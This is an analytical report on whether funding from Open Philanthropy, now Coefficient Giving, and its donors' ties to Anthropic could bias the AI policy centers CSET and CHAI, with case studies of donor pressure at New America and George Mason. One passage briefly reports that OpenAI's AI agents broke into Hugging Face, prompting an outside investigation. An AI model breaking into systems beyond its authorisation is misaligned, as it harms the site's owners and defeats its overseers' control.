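Luke Muehlhauser investigated the $8 million grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for CSET in January 2021. He also served on Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced that he was stepping down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, and Longterm Wiki dates the announcement to May 29, 2024.

| Date | Support for the centers | The funder's board ties |
|---|---|---|
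| 2016 | CHAI launch grant, $5.56 million | Karnofsky has not yet joined OpenAI's board |
| January 2019 | CSET launch grant, $55 million | Karnofsky is on OpenAI's board |
| January 2021 | CSET, $8 million | Muehlhauser investigates the grant; Karnofsky leaves OpenAI's board at some point in the year |
| August 2021 | CSET, $38.92 million | Muehlhauser may have joined Anthropic's board |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy updates the amount of CHAI's renewal | Muehlhauser is on Anthropic's board |

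The date Muehlhauser joined is missing. He probably joined early, because Anthropic thanked him for helping it through its "first phase of growth". But the company was founded only in 2021, so an overlap with the January grant is unlikely. The August grant is more important to check, because it was nearly five times as large and Anthropic already existed by then.

Any overlap in 2021 would have been a mild conflict, since Anthropic was new and had little for CSET to judge, but the conflict grew with the company. Muehlhauser reportedly resigned because the seat clashed with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. One critic was puzzled, arguing that a company that sincerely wants strong AI rules should not mind a director whose employer campaigns for them. But leaving the board was the cleanest solution, because a director owes loyalty to the company even when a proposed rule would cost it money,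 while a grantmaker should be free to support that rule.

### Moskovitz's investment

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million Series A in 2021. He invested separately from Open Philanthropy, so the deal did not go through the staff who assessed grants to the centers. The investment still gave the couple who provided most of Open Philanthropy's money a financial interest in a frontier lab.

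Whatever he kept has probably risen greatly in value. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025 and around $1.1 trillion the day after its stock market debut on November 19, 2026, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is about an eighteenfold increase, although early investors gained less because the company issued new shares.

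It is harder to establish how many shares he has, or whether he or a charity owns them. American companies going public must generally name anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares. At Anthropic's size, 5 percent of the whole company would be worth about $55 billion, so an investor could have a stake worth billions of dollars without being named. Anyone who sold shares in the offering should be listed as a selling stockholder.

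A stake in Anthropic could gain or lose him a fortune, but it would give him little control over the company. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says that a company owned by its seven co-founders would have 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. A separate trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board.

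Charities that own Anthropic shares do not always vote them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes filing exhibits that include two irrevocable agreements letting Dario Amodei vote shares that belong to charitable shareholders. These agreements are not evidence about Moskovitz's stake, but they are a reason to ask, when a stake is said to "belong to charity", who votes it and who decides when to sell.

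If Good Ventures owned the shares, its tax return should list them among its investments. Other kinds of nonprofit can disclose much less, and Moskovitz would not have to disclose a small personal holding.

### The funder's disclosures and conflict rules

In August 2017, five months after disclosing Karnofsky's engagement and housemates, Open Philanthropy generally stopped including relationships on its public grant pages. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it also removed most of the old disclosures. Grant investigators still had to report relevant relationships internally, and the people approving a grant considered them before deciding.

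Open Philanthropy cited the privacy of its staff and grantees as its reason for not publishing the ties that staff disclosed. That reason is fair for friendships and romances, but much less persuasive for board seats and shares in AI companies. Because of this policy, the page on CSET's $8 million grant identifies Muehlhauser as the investigator but doesn't show whether he disclosed any ties. He may have had none at the time.

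The current rules are stricter in some ways. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant investigators to list relevant relationships and financial interests and update the list at least once a year. The list covers family, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, among others. The legal team can then bring in an independent reviewer, require recusal, or have the investigator inform the people approving the grant. This is better than CSET's process, where the project lead helps make that decision.

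Coefficient Giving also discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, particularly those of grantees, and suggests they attend as observers instead. An earlier version of the policy, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, had no separate section on boards, so this guidance is probably new. It would have applied to Karnofsky's seat, because OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, but not clearly to Muehlhauser's, because Anthropic is a for-profit company. Coefficient Giving's general rules on conflicts and outside payments could still apply to Muehlhauser's seat, and its full internal policy may go further than the public summary.

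Coefficient Giving bars staff from trading on confidential information and from trading in companies on an unpublished restricted list. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic shares, so readers would benefit from knowing whether Anthropic is on that list. The policy summary also omits whether staff must sell shares they already own.

The biggest limit of these rules is that they are for "team members". The summary does not mention the investments of the donors whose money the team gives away. A grant investigator with $5,000 of Anthropic stock might have to step aside from a grant, while a donor with far more could remain on the board that oversees the whole organization. Coefficient Giving may have separate rules for directors, but the summary does not describe them.

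### How many donors is Coefficient Giving?

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025. Outside donors supplied over $200 million of that, more than double their total the year before. But total giving also rose by over 50 percent, so Good Ventures' share fell only from about 85 to 80 percent, based on these round figures. In dollars, Coefficient Giving relied on Good Ventures more, because Good Ventures' giving rose by roughly $230 million and everyone else's by about $100 million.

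Suppose a center gets $10 million a year through Coefficient Giving, with the average mix of donors. About $8 million comes from Good Ventures and $2 million from others. The center might keep the $2 million if Moskovitz's fortune collapsed, but it would probably lose all $10 million if Coefficient Giving's staff lost confidence in it, since the other donors rely on the same staff for advice. A researcher wondering whether it is safe to offend the funder should therefore count Coefficient Giving as one donor.

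The average may not apply to any particular grant, because Coefficient Giving now divides its work among 13 funds that pool money from several donors, and the mix of donors can differ from one fund to the next. This would affect any renewal of the two centers' grants. It hardly affects them so far, because most of their known grants date from when Good Ventures supplied nearly all the money.

### New donors from the AI industry

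Many of the next donors are likely to have made their money in AI. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient Giving a favorite of Anthropic executives and predicts that it will be one of two main vehicles for the new wealth, along with the OpenAI Foundation. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic both list their shares, as Anthropic now has.

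Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). If they gave 5 percent of the pledged amount each year and sent a tenth of that through Coefficient Giving, the organization would receive $560 million a year. That is well over twice what all its donors other than Good Ventures gave in 2025, and would be more than a third of its total funding if existing donors gave as much as before. The founders have not announced such a plan, and Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that their pledges are not legally binding.

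Money on this scale would make Coefficient Giving much less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. A center it supports would have some protection if the couple lost interest in AI or their other investments did badly. But the new donors would be strongly linked to one company, because the value of what they can give rises and falls with its share price. Anthropic's shares fell from about $97 to $85 in the day after their debut. On paper, that cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $16 billion, twice the total assets Good Ventures had in mid-2024.

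Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that charities remember the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which led to demands that grantees return its money. Donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares should not carry that risk, but a center would still have to worry about gifts it had not yet received.

The inherited conflict of interest would also grow, because the co-founders run Anthropic and control most of its general shareholder vote, whereas Moskovitz is an outside investor. If the co-founders paid for research on AI regulation through a pooled fund, CSET's donor list might show only Coefficient Giving's name. Coefficient Giving could avoid this by publishing each fund's donors, or by not using money from AI company staff for grants to centers that judge those companies. Donors from competing labs would offset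 one another's influence on some questions, but would barely do so on rules that every lab dislikes.

### Could a stake in Anthropic influence grants?

If Congress considered requiring every frontier lab to run safety tests that Anthropic already runs, an Anthropic shareholder could profit by funding research in favor of the rule, which would cost Anthropic little and its competitors a lot. A donor who only feared dangerous AI might fund the same research, so a reader could not tell the motive from a list of grants. It would be even harder to detect a donor who avoided funding scrutiny of Anthropic, because the sign would be a lack of studies on, say, whether the company keeps its safety promises.

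CSET's *Decoding Intentions* shows why the suspicion is hard to dismiss or prove. The paper compared Anthropic favorably with OpenAI in October 2023, after Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and probably while Muehlhauser was on its board. A reader could reasonably have wanted to know about those ties. But Toner sat on OpenAI's board, so her most obvious conflict of interest would have favored OpenAI. The two companies' conduct could also easily explain the comparison.

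One reply to the suspicion is that profits from Moskovitz's shares will go to charity. This is plausible, since Stanford PACS reports that he and Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures. Greed is therefore an unlikely motive, but the couple could still want the shares to rise. A philanthropist who plans to spend the gains on malaria vaccines has a good reason to hope Anthropic does well, and may more easily excuse a bias that serves a good cause.

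Coefficient Giving's staff make the grants, and Moskovitz is unlikely to study each of the hundreds made in his name. This is good protection against a donor who wants to meddle in a single study, but weaker protection against a general bias in the funding, because he and Tuna sit on the boards that oversee the staff, and the staff know where the money comes from. Some staff also had ties of their own, as Karnofsky's and Muehlhauser's board seats show.

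The funder's grantees criticize AI companies, which defenders can also cite as evidence that the Anthropic stake does not influence grants. For example, Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That work is valuable, but an Anthropic shareholder might want OpenAI scrutinized anyway. Equally close scrutiny of Anthropic would be much better evidence.

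The timing is a stronger defense for the funder. Open Philanthropy launched CHAI five years before Anthropic existed, and just over half of its money for CSET came from the 2019 launch grant. Neither center was created to help Anthropic, and the funder had published its worries about AI long before Moskovitz had shares to protect. A stake could have influenced only later decisions, such as the 2021 renewals and any still to come.

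Coefficient Giving's files could show whether its ties to Anthropic influenced its grants. The rejected proposals would be the most useful. If the funder turned down strong plans to examine Anthropic while approving similar plans about OpenAI or Google, that would be hard to explain innocently. Records of recusals on grants to groups that assess Anthropic would show whether staff treat the company as a conflict of interest.

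Outsiders can look at policies where Anthropic's profits and public safety conflict, such as a limit on training that would stop Anthropic as well as its competitors. If the funder pays for serious work in favor of such limits, its stake in Anthropic probably isn't influencing its grants. Outsiders could also compare the funder's grants before and after Moskovitz sells his shares, if he does. They would need to know when he sold, and he could make the comparison possible by publishing how many Anthropic shares he has, who holds them and who votes them.

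## Published work and public positions: do the centers follow their funder?

Since 2023, critics have accused Open Philanthropy of using its grants to steer American AI policy. People at CSET and CHAI have sometimes taken positions that conflict with the funder's views or interests, which should be rare if the centers served that purpose. CSET researchers have questioned a policy idea that several of the funder's other grantees promote, and CHAI's founder called for a pause that would have stopped a company in which the funder's main donor had invested. But published work cannot show what researchers decided not to write.

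### The charge, from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 Politico reported on a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Washington. The article was part of a series by Brendan Bordelon, which *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles* describes as an investigation of groups connected to AI safety and effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarizes findings that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics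 feared that the fellows' interest in long-term risks would distract Congress from immediate rules to restrain technology companies.

The strongest form of the criticism is that one donor can make a single view seem to have several independent sources, even if nobody lies or takes orders. For example, a senator might hear about catastrophic AI risk from a fellow in her office, read about it in a think tank's report, and hear about it again from an expert witness. She would count three opinions, but one donor may have funded all three sources. That donor's main backer also owned part of a company that the new rules would govern.

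Later critics went further. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk and identified Open Philanthropy as by far their largest donor. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, linked warnings about AI to Anthropic's supporters. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated slowdown.

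These critics disagree about what the money is for. In 2023, some complained that worry about distant risks would spare companies from regulation. By 2025, Sacks was complaining that the same donors wanted too much regulation. A center could hardly do both, so it matters which charge its work is cited to support.

Open Philanthropy told Fortune that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realize its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made two better replies to Sacks. He argued that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasize, and that a risk is no less real because some rich people believe in it. Sacks had cited polls in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ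 in too many ways for that gap to measure the effect of one donor's grants.

Johnston (2026) argued in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were promoting these accusations for their own ends. He also acknowledged that many well-funded groups were trying to get their message about AI risk to the public, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. Industry backing is a reason to check the critics' claims, but those claims could still be true.

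Coefficient Giving does not deny wanting its grantees' expertise to reach government. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor in September 2026 that philanthropy could build technical expertise before governments were ready to regulate, and that regulators might later hire the people it had supported. Whether the donor's opinions reach government along with that expertise remains in dispute.

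### What critics say about CSET's staff

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes the most specific claims about CSET. Jason Matheny left CSET for senior White House posts in March 2021. There he brought in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's CyberAI program, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Buchanan became a key architect of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls in place.

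The article puts Open Philanthropy's support for CSET at $97 million between 2019 and 2021, apparently excluding the $8 million grant of January 2021. Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that AI fellows hired under the same law might be serving their organizations' funders, and named Moskovitz.

Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. The documents partly support him. Georgetown kept paying his salary while he worked in the White House, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so Politico's complaint about privately paid fellows doesn't apply to him.

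The dates also weaken the suggestion that CSET promoted chip controls for Anthropic's benefit. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a CSET brief from January 2021, discussed the security benefits of China's dependence on foreign chips. Anthropic was founded that year and sent its letter to the Trump administration four years later. Moskovitz could still have profited from a policy that CSET had favored for other reasons.

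According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The transfer ends most of his personal financial interest in the company, but not his charity's.

The article concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them, and Matheny fits that description. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, summarizing Politico's reporting, calls him a well-known effective altruist, so he probably needed no instructions from the funder.

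CSET says its agenda comes from its researchers and the people they advise. According to CSET, Murdick said in 2021 that experts shaped the agenda. Some research begins with questions from policymakers, according to CSET's funding policy. Taking these questions is a good way to stay useful, but it does not completely separate the agenda from the funder, because Open Philanthropy was also paying for fellows in some of the offices that might send them.

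### Chips and export controls

The funder's 2019 case for creating CSET is the best statement of its early views on the center's subjects. In it, the funder worried about premature regulation and a single-minded pursuit of technological superiority. On narrower questions, other grantees' work gives a rough idea of what the funder was willing to support, though no funder agrees with everything it pays for.

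CSET argued that advanced AI needs advanced chips. According to a news story on its site, a report by its researchers put the cutoff at the 12-nanometer generation and below, which is now badly out of date. American companies led in designing such chips, and South Korea's Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC led in making them, so CSET argued that the United States and friendly democracies could decide who got them. It wrote that it was in these countries' strategic interest for China to keep relying on them for these chips.

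This only partly agrees with what Open Philanthropy had published. Keeping a rival dependent is a way of staying ahead, and the funder had warned against making staying ahead the only goal. But according to CSET's summary of another paper, CSET also asked which export controls would serve aims such as stability, a question close to the funder's own concerns.

By 2023, other groups funded by Open Philanthropy were working on the same policy. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that some of Washington's new AI think tanks wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China. One of the new groups, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), began publishing only in September 2023, more than two years after Khan's brief. If the funder's circle came to favor chip controls, it may have learned the idea from CSET. That would fit Jordan Schneider's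 theory that Matheny had persuaded the funders to think about China.

Once the controls existed, CSET also compared them with chip datasheets. It found that the rules covered a few general-purpose processors and a chip made by Tesla, "whether BIS intended this or not". BIS is the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls. This finding is useful to exporters and officials, and has no obvious connection to any donor's opinions.

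### Two studies that questioned the importance of computing power

In January 2022, two CSET researchers argued in *AI and Compute* that the growth in computing power behind recent AI progress was about to slow (Lohn and Musser, 2022). They started from an OpenAI estimate that the computing used to train the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a more than elevenfold increase each year, and asked what it would cost to sustain that rate.

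At the prices of the time, a model on the trend line would have cost about $450 million to train by the end of 2021, and more than the annual output of the US economy by June 2026. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, that second date would move only to May 2027. The researchers also expected a shortage of chips, and congestion as thousands of processors exchanged results. They concluded that the trend would break well before 2026 and that governments should put more effort into developing and attracting talented researchers.

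CSET was right about the slowdown in the growth of training compute. CNAS's *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) put that growth at 350 million times over 13 years, a doubling every five and a half months. That is still about four- or fivefold a year, and much of what CSET expected to follow from the slowdown has not happened. A later CSET paper, *Summary of Scaling AI*, reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing, but AI companies have since spent far more on computing power, and their models have kept improving quickly.

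CSET's second study, from April 2023, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, who more often named talent than computing power as important to a project's success. The survey's lead author, Micah Musser, wrote in *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, published in The Hill, that a majority would spend extra money on hiring and only a fifth would put computing power first. He thought policies built around computing power, including the new chip controls, might work less well than many people assumed. CSET wrote in its summary that computing power is not an "all-purpose lever" for promoting AI progress.

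The results are mixed. Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, a law firm's summary, reports that over three quarters of researchers cited limited computing power as a reason for revising projects. It also reports that 59 percent thought computing power had been the main driver of AI progress in the past decade, but only 40 percent expected it to be in the next. CSET itself warned that researchers may overrate the importance of researchers.

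Both studies disagree with other groups that receive money from the same funder. CNAS, a Washington think tank, described computing power as a lever that governments use on AI. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares computing power to oil and steel, and disputes the view that it is one input among many, similar in importance to talent or data. CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI?* contrasts its own findings with the "predominant narrative".

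Still, neither study was far from views held in the funder's circles. *On AI and Compute*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, reports that the researcher Ben Garfinkel had also argued that progress driven by such rapid growth in computing was unsustainable. Lohn and Musser thanked Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for his comments. Musser's article in The Hill gave AI safety as one example of research that deserved more government support, citing a study that put safety work at perhaps only 2 percent of the field. A donor concerned about AI safety could have disliked his doubts about chip controls but welcomed his call for more support for safety research.

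The two researchers also worked in CyberAI, which had separate funding from the Hewlett Foundation. Having a second funder may have made it easier to question the first one's favored ideas. But Buchanan, who helped design the chip controls, had run the same program, so its funding did not lead everyone there to the same position. Comparing CyberAI's publications with those of the rest of CSET would be a good small test of whether diverse funding matters.

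### China research and state AI laws

Much of CSET's China research is about facts that a donor's preferences could not easily change. Schneider credited the center with translating more than 100 Chinese policy documents. William Hannas, its lead analyst at launch, had built his career well outside the funder's circle. According to Open Philanthropy, he had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology.

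In one study, CSET examined the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in late 2020 with state backing, and described the institute's goal as software that equals or surpasses human thinking in many or all respects. This finding supports the funder's belief that general AI deserves serious attention. It could also encourage the kind of race the funder feared, because American officials may want to build such systems faster if they learn that China is trying to. The study is therefore not clear evidence for or against CSET's independence.

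CSET's *States are regulating AI when Congress won’t. Don’t take away their power* (2025) describes a June 2025 opinion piece in which three of the center's researchers cautioned against a Senate proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, arguing that it would harm innovation and national security. The piece came close to policy advocacy, which CSET's funding policy rules out ("We do not advocate for policies"), though the policy allows researchers to assess which actions would promote security.

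On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. President Trump revived the idea in December by signing an executive order aimed at state AI laws.

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a position on the ban. Its 2019 worry about premature regulation might have been a reason to support the ban, but Berger's 2026 remark that companies should not necessarily regulate themselves suggests a reason to oppose it.

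CSET's position is very weak evidence of the funder's influence, because people with no connection to the funder held it too. The conservative Heritage Foundation published *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*. On the left, Kak and Myers-West, who lead the AI Now Institute, defended state laws on deepfake pornography, election material and health insurers' use of AI. Think tanks such as the Center for Data Innovation supported the ban on state AI laws. Castro (2025), writing for the center, warned of a costly patchwork in *Congress Should Preempt Onslaught of State AI Laws*.

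The opinion piece does count against Politico's version of the charge, which was that the network was distracting lawmakers from rules on immediate harms. CSET's staff were defending state laws, which mostly deal with those harms.

### Russell and Dragan at CHAI

CHAI mostly publishes technical research, so its professors' public statements are easier to compare with the funder's views. Stuart Russell's best-known statement is the March 2023 letter he signed, which called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI systems.

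The letter expressed a worry about advanced AI that the funder shared, but it conflicted with the funder's ties to Anthropic, which a pause would have stopped. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy employee probably sat on its board at the time. The letter may also have conflicted with the funder's strategy. In a forum discussion, *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a commenter cited the pause campaigner Holly Elmore's claim that many effective altruist institutions avoided funding public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence. This secondhand claim does not establish what Open Philanthropy thought of the letter.

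Russell suffered no visible penalty for signing the letter. Thirteen months later, Open Philanthropy changed the amount of CHAI's renewal grant, apparently upward. His later criticism of the AI race, including his testimony against OpenAI, is too recent for any effect on the next grant to be visible. But Russell has tenure, and a postdoc paid from the grant would take a larger risk by signing a similar letter.

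Anca Dragan took a different view. In an undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Anca Dragan*, she wrote that she was "highly skeptical" that current progress could be extrapolated to general AI anytime soon. She thought even narrow systems could have side effects catastrophic for society, and wanted designers to be able to anticipate them. General-purpose models have advanced a great deal in recent years, so she may have changed her mind.

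Russell's and Dragan's differing views show that CHAI does not require its professors to agree about when general AI will arrive, but they are weak evidence that the funder tolerates dissent. Berger told Semafor that Open Philanthropy became interested in AI risk when it thought a disaster was unlikely but would matter enormously if it happened. A professor who doubted that general AI was near could accept that reasoning. Dragan also wrote her profile for an organization that worries about AI risk, in answer to a question about why she cared. A CHAI professor who called AI risk research a waste of money would be a much better test of the funder's tolerance, but such a person would have had little reason to join.

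### Why agreement and disagreement prove so little

A publication is good evidence of a center's independence or compliance only if one kind of center would have been much more likely to publish it than the other. Suppose a reader thinks CSET is equally likely to be independent or compliant. If a compliant center had a 90 percent chance of opposing the ban on state laws, and an independent one had an 80 percent chance, the opinion piece should raise the reader's estimate of the probability that CSET is compliant only from 50 to 53 percent.

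The survey of AI researchers could be stronger evidence of independence. If a compliant center had a 20 percent chance of publishing it and an independent one had a 60 percent chance, the estimated probability that the center is compliant would fall from 50 to 25 percent. These percentages are invented, and the actual change depends on how much the funder minded the survey. If it did not mind at all, both kinds of center would be equally likely to publish it, and the estimate would stay at 50 percent.

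Agreement between a center and its funder is especially hard to interpret because the funder may have chosen people who already shared its views. Russell and Matheny might have written the same things with another donor's money, if they could have found it. Critics are right to care that the funder gave them more staff and time than people with other opinions had, but that is different from paying for particular conclusions.

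Disagreement with a funder can also be a misleading sign of independence. A donor can tolerate dissent on small matters and even benefits from it, because a center that sometimes contradicts its funder is more believable when it agrees. Toner's 2023 paper criticizing OpenAI, for instance, took courage but posed little danger to Open Philanthropy. The hardest subjects for CSET would be those that could embarrass its funder, such as whether privately paid fellows change the laws Congress writes, or whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises.

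CSET studies AI policy and the AI workforce. If think tanks with other donors repeatedly studied a subject in those fields and CSET never did, that would be a reason to suspect that CSET avoided it for fear of its funder's reaction, but it would not be proof. Researchers also leave subjects alone because they lack data, because someone else has already done the work, or because nobody on the staff is interested, and an outsider cannot tell which reason applies.

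### A better test

A fairer study would set its questions before anyone read the publications. These could include whether governments should limit the training of large models, whether the benefits of chip controls outweigh their drawbacks, and whether catastrophic risk deserves more attention than present harms. The investigators would then collect papers, opinion pieces and testimony from both centers and a comparison group, and remove names, employers and acknowledgments.

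At least two readers would score each text separately without knowing who paid for it. Some would recognize CSET's style or an author's favorite argument, so the investigators should ask them to guess the source. If they guessed correctly much more often than chance, the blinding would have failed.

Next, the study would compare what each researcher wrote before and after receiving the funder's money. It would need a comparison group of people with similar training, seniority and earlier views whose funding came from elsewhere, because an event such as the release of ChatGPT may change everyone's opinions about AI. In this invented example, the figures are the share of texts that favor limits on AI training.

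| Group | Before the grant | After the grant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The center's researchers | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
| Comparison researchers | 40% | 52% | +12 points |

The center's researchers were already 20 points more favorable to limits before the grant, which is a selection effect. Their views then moved 15 points, but a 12-point change also happened without the funder's money, so the grant can explain at most 3 points. A critic who saw only the final 23-point gap might blame all of it on the donor.

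Testing whether the centers follow their funder would be difficult in practice. CSET did not exist before its founding grant, so investigators would need its staff's writing from earlier jobs as a baseline, and former intelligence analysts may have published little. In AI safety, few researchers without Coefficient Giving funding would be available for comparison, since by one estimate it supplies over half of the field's money. Researchers at other institutions have their own donors, some of whom have a commercial interest in what the research concludes.

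The centers are also small. With about 60 people in each group, roughly the size of CSET's staff in 2023, a simple comparison would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 25 percentage points but would probably miss a difference of 10 points. Reliably detecting the smaller difference would require nearly 400 people per group. A study of all the funder's AI policy grantees could find smaller effects, but it would be less informative about any one center.

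Testing whether centers follow their funder would also require a dated record of the funder's own opinions. Some philanthropies state theirs publicly. Omidyar Network (2025), for example, opposed the executive order on state AI laws and disclosed in the same statement that it invests in AI companies. If Coefficient Giving stated its positions publicly more often, outsiders could see whether its grantees' views moved toward its own. But grantees would also learn what their funder wanted to hear.

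The study could also follow researchers who leave the centers for jobs with other donors. If they become noticeably more critical of Coefficient Giving or Anthropic while comparable researchers do not, self-censorship would be a plausible explanation.

No published study appears to have tested either center in this way. A small team could do most of the work with public documents, but it would need the centers' help to learn about projects that were never published. Each center could give the team a confidential list of the projects it has considered and dropped since opening, with the reasons recorded at the time.

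## Documented incidents: when donors constrained research institutions

In 2017 the Washington think tank New America expelled a team that had praised a fine against Google, a New America donor. In 2018 George Mason University released agreements that had given donors a role in choosing professors. In 2024 Good Ventures, the source of most of CSET's and CHAI's funding, stopped funding several fields without finding fault with the work. No comparable incident at CSET or CHAI appears to be on public record. But one could have gone unreported, because outsiders learned about these three cases through leaked emails, a court case and an unusually open donor, which most institutions don't have.

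### New America and Google, 2017

Google, Eric Schmidt (the chairman of its parent company) and his family's foundation had given the think tank New America more than $21 million since 1999, according to The New York Times' *Google Critic Ousted From Think Tank Funded by the Tech Giant* (2017). Schmidt had chaired New America until 2016, and its main conference room was called the "Eric Schmidt Ideas Lab".

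Barry Lynn led Open Markets, a New America team that studied monopolies. In June 2016 the team held a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren warned about the power of large companies. The Intercept (2017) obtained Lynn's side of the emails leading up to the conference. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, asked why Google had not been told about the event in advance. Lynn answered that the event was public and that his team did not normally alert companies to its work. Slaughter told him to "just THINK" about how he was endangering other people's funding, and mentioned that she was trying to expand the relationship with Google.

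In late June 2017, European regulators fined Google $2.7 billion for breaking antitrust law. Open Markets posted a 150-word statement that praised the fine and urged American regulators to be tougher. According to Lynn, Schmidt then told Slaughter he was displeased. The statement disappeared from New America's website and returned a few hours later. New America attributed the disappearance to an unintentional internal problem. Within days, Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets had to leave.

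She offered Lynn two months to turn the team into a separate organization, provided neither side disparaged the other (Cohen, 2018, *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?*). Lynn went to the Times instead. New America fired him on August 30, the day the story appeared.

Slaughter called the implication that Google had lobbied for the team's removal "absolutely false". In a statement from New America (2017), she blamed the removal on Lynn's repeated refusal to meet the organization's standards of openness and collegiality. Google also denied any role, and its spokesperson said in The Intercept's *Google-Funded Think Tank Fired Google Critics After They Dared Criticize Google* (2017) that Schmidt had never threatened to cut off funding. The spokesperson would not deny that Schmidt was displeased, but said that "displeasure and pressure are two totally different things".

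The donor could have influenced the firing even if both denials are accurate. Slaughter had connected Lynn's work with fundraising in her own emails a year earlier, so she did not need a threat from Schmidt to see the risk to funding. At a staff meeting after the firing, she said that "basic courtesy" required warning funders about bad news. Outsiders cannot establish whether she would have fired an equally uncooperative colleague whose work offended no donor.

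New America's board hired a consultant, Jon Huggett, who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with the organization. Most were confident of its intellectual independence and did not attribute Lynn's departure to funder pressure. That counts in Slaughter's favor, although the members of Lynn's team, who had the most reason to disagree, had left or were leaving. New America began publishing how much each donor gave and for what purpose. It decided against an official policy on whether staff should give donors advance warning.

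Google was not a dominant donor. Its $21 million, including Schmidt's money, averages about $1.2 million a year, or 3 percent of New America's 2016 revenue of $38 million. The share may have been higher in recent years, but all corporate donors together supplied only 12 percent of revenue in 2016. But New America was short of money. It had no endowment, and according to Cohen it went into 2017 expecting its net assets to fall by $11 million. A chief executive in that position can have reason to avoid upsetting even a donor who provides a few percent of revenue.

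Google kept giving to New America, and New America's *Our Funders* (2026) lists it in the band that starts at $1 million. Google.org's 2025 gift to CSET was at least 7 percent of CSET's budget in a typical year. That is probably a larger share than Google was contributing to New America's budget when New America expelled Lynn's team.

### George Mason University's gift agreements, 2018

Donors to George Mason, a public university in Virginia, had negotiated their influence in advance. The Charles Koch Foundation, a libertarian industrialist's charity, paid for professors at the university's Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank. Academe Blog's *I Guess It Depends on What You Mean by Influence* (2018) describes million-dollar deals that created a five-member committee to select one or more professors and a fund to pay their salaries.

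The foundation named two of the five people who voted on the choice of professor, according to ThinkProgress, a left-leaning news site. It therefore needed only one more vote for a majority. It could also appoint people to advisory boards with the power to fire professors who fell below agreed standards.

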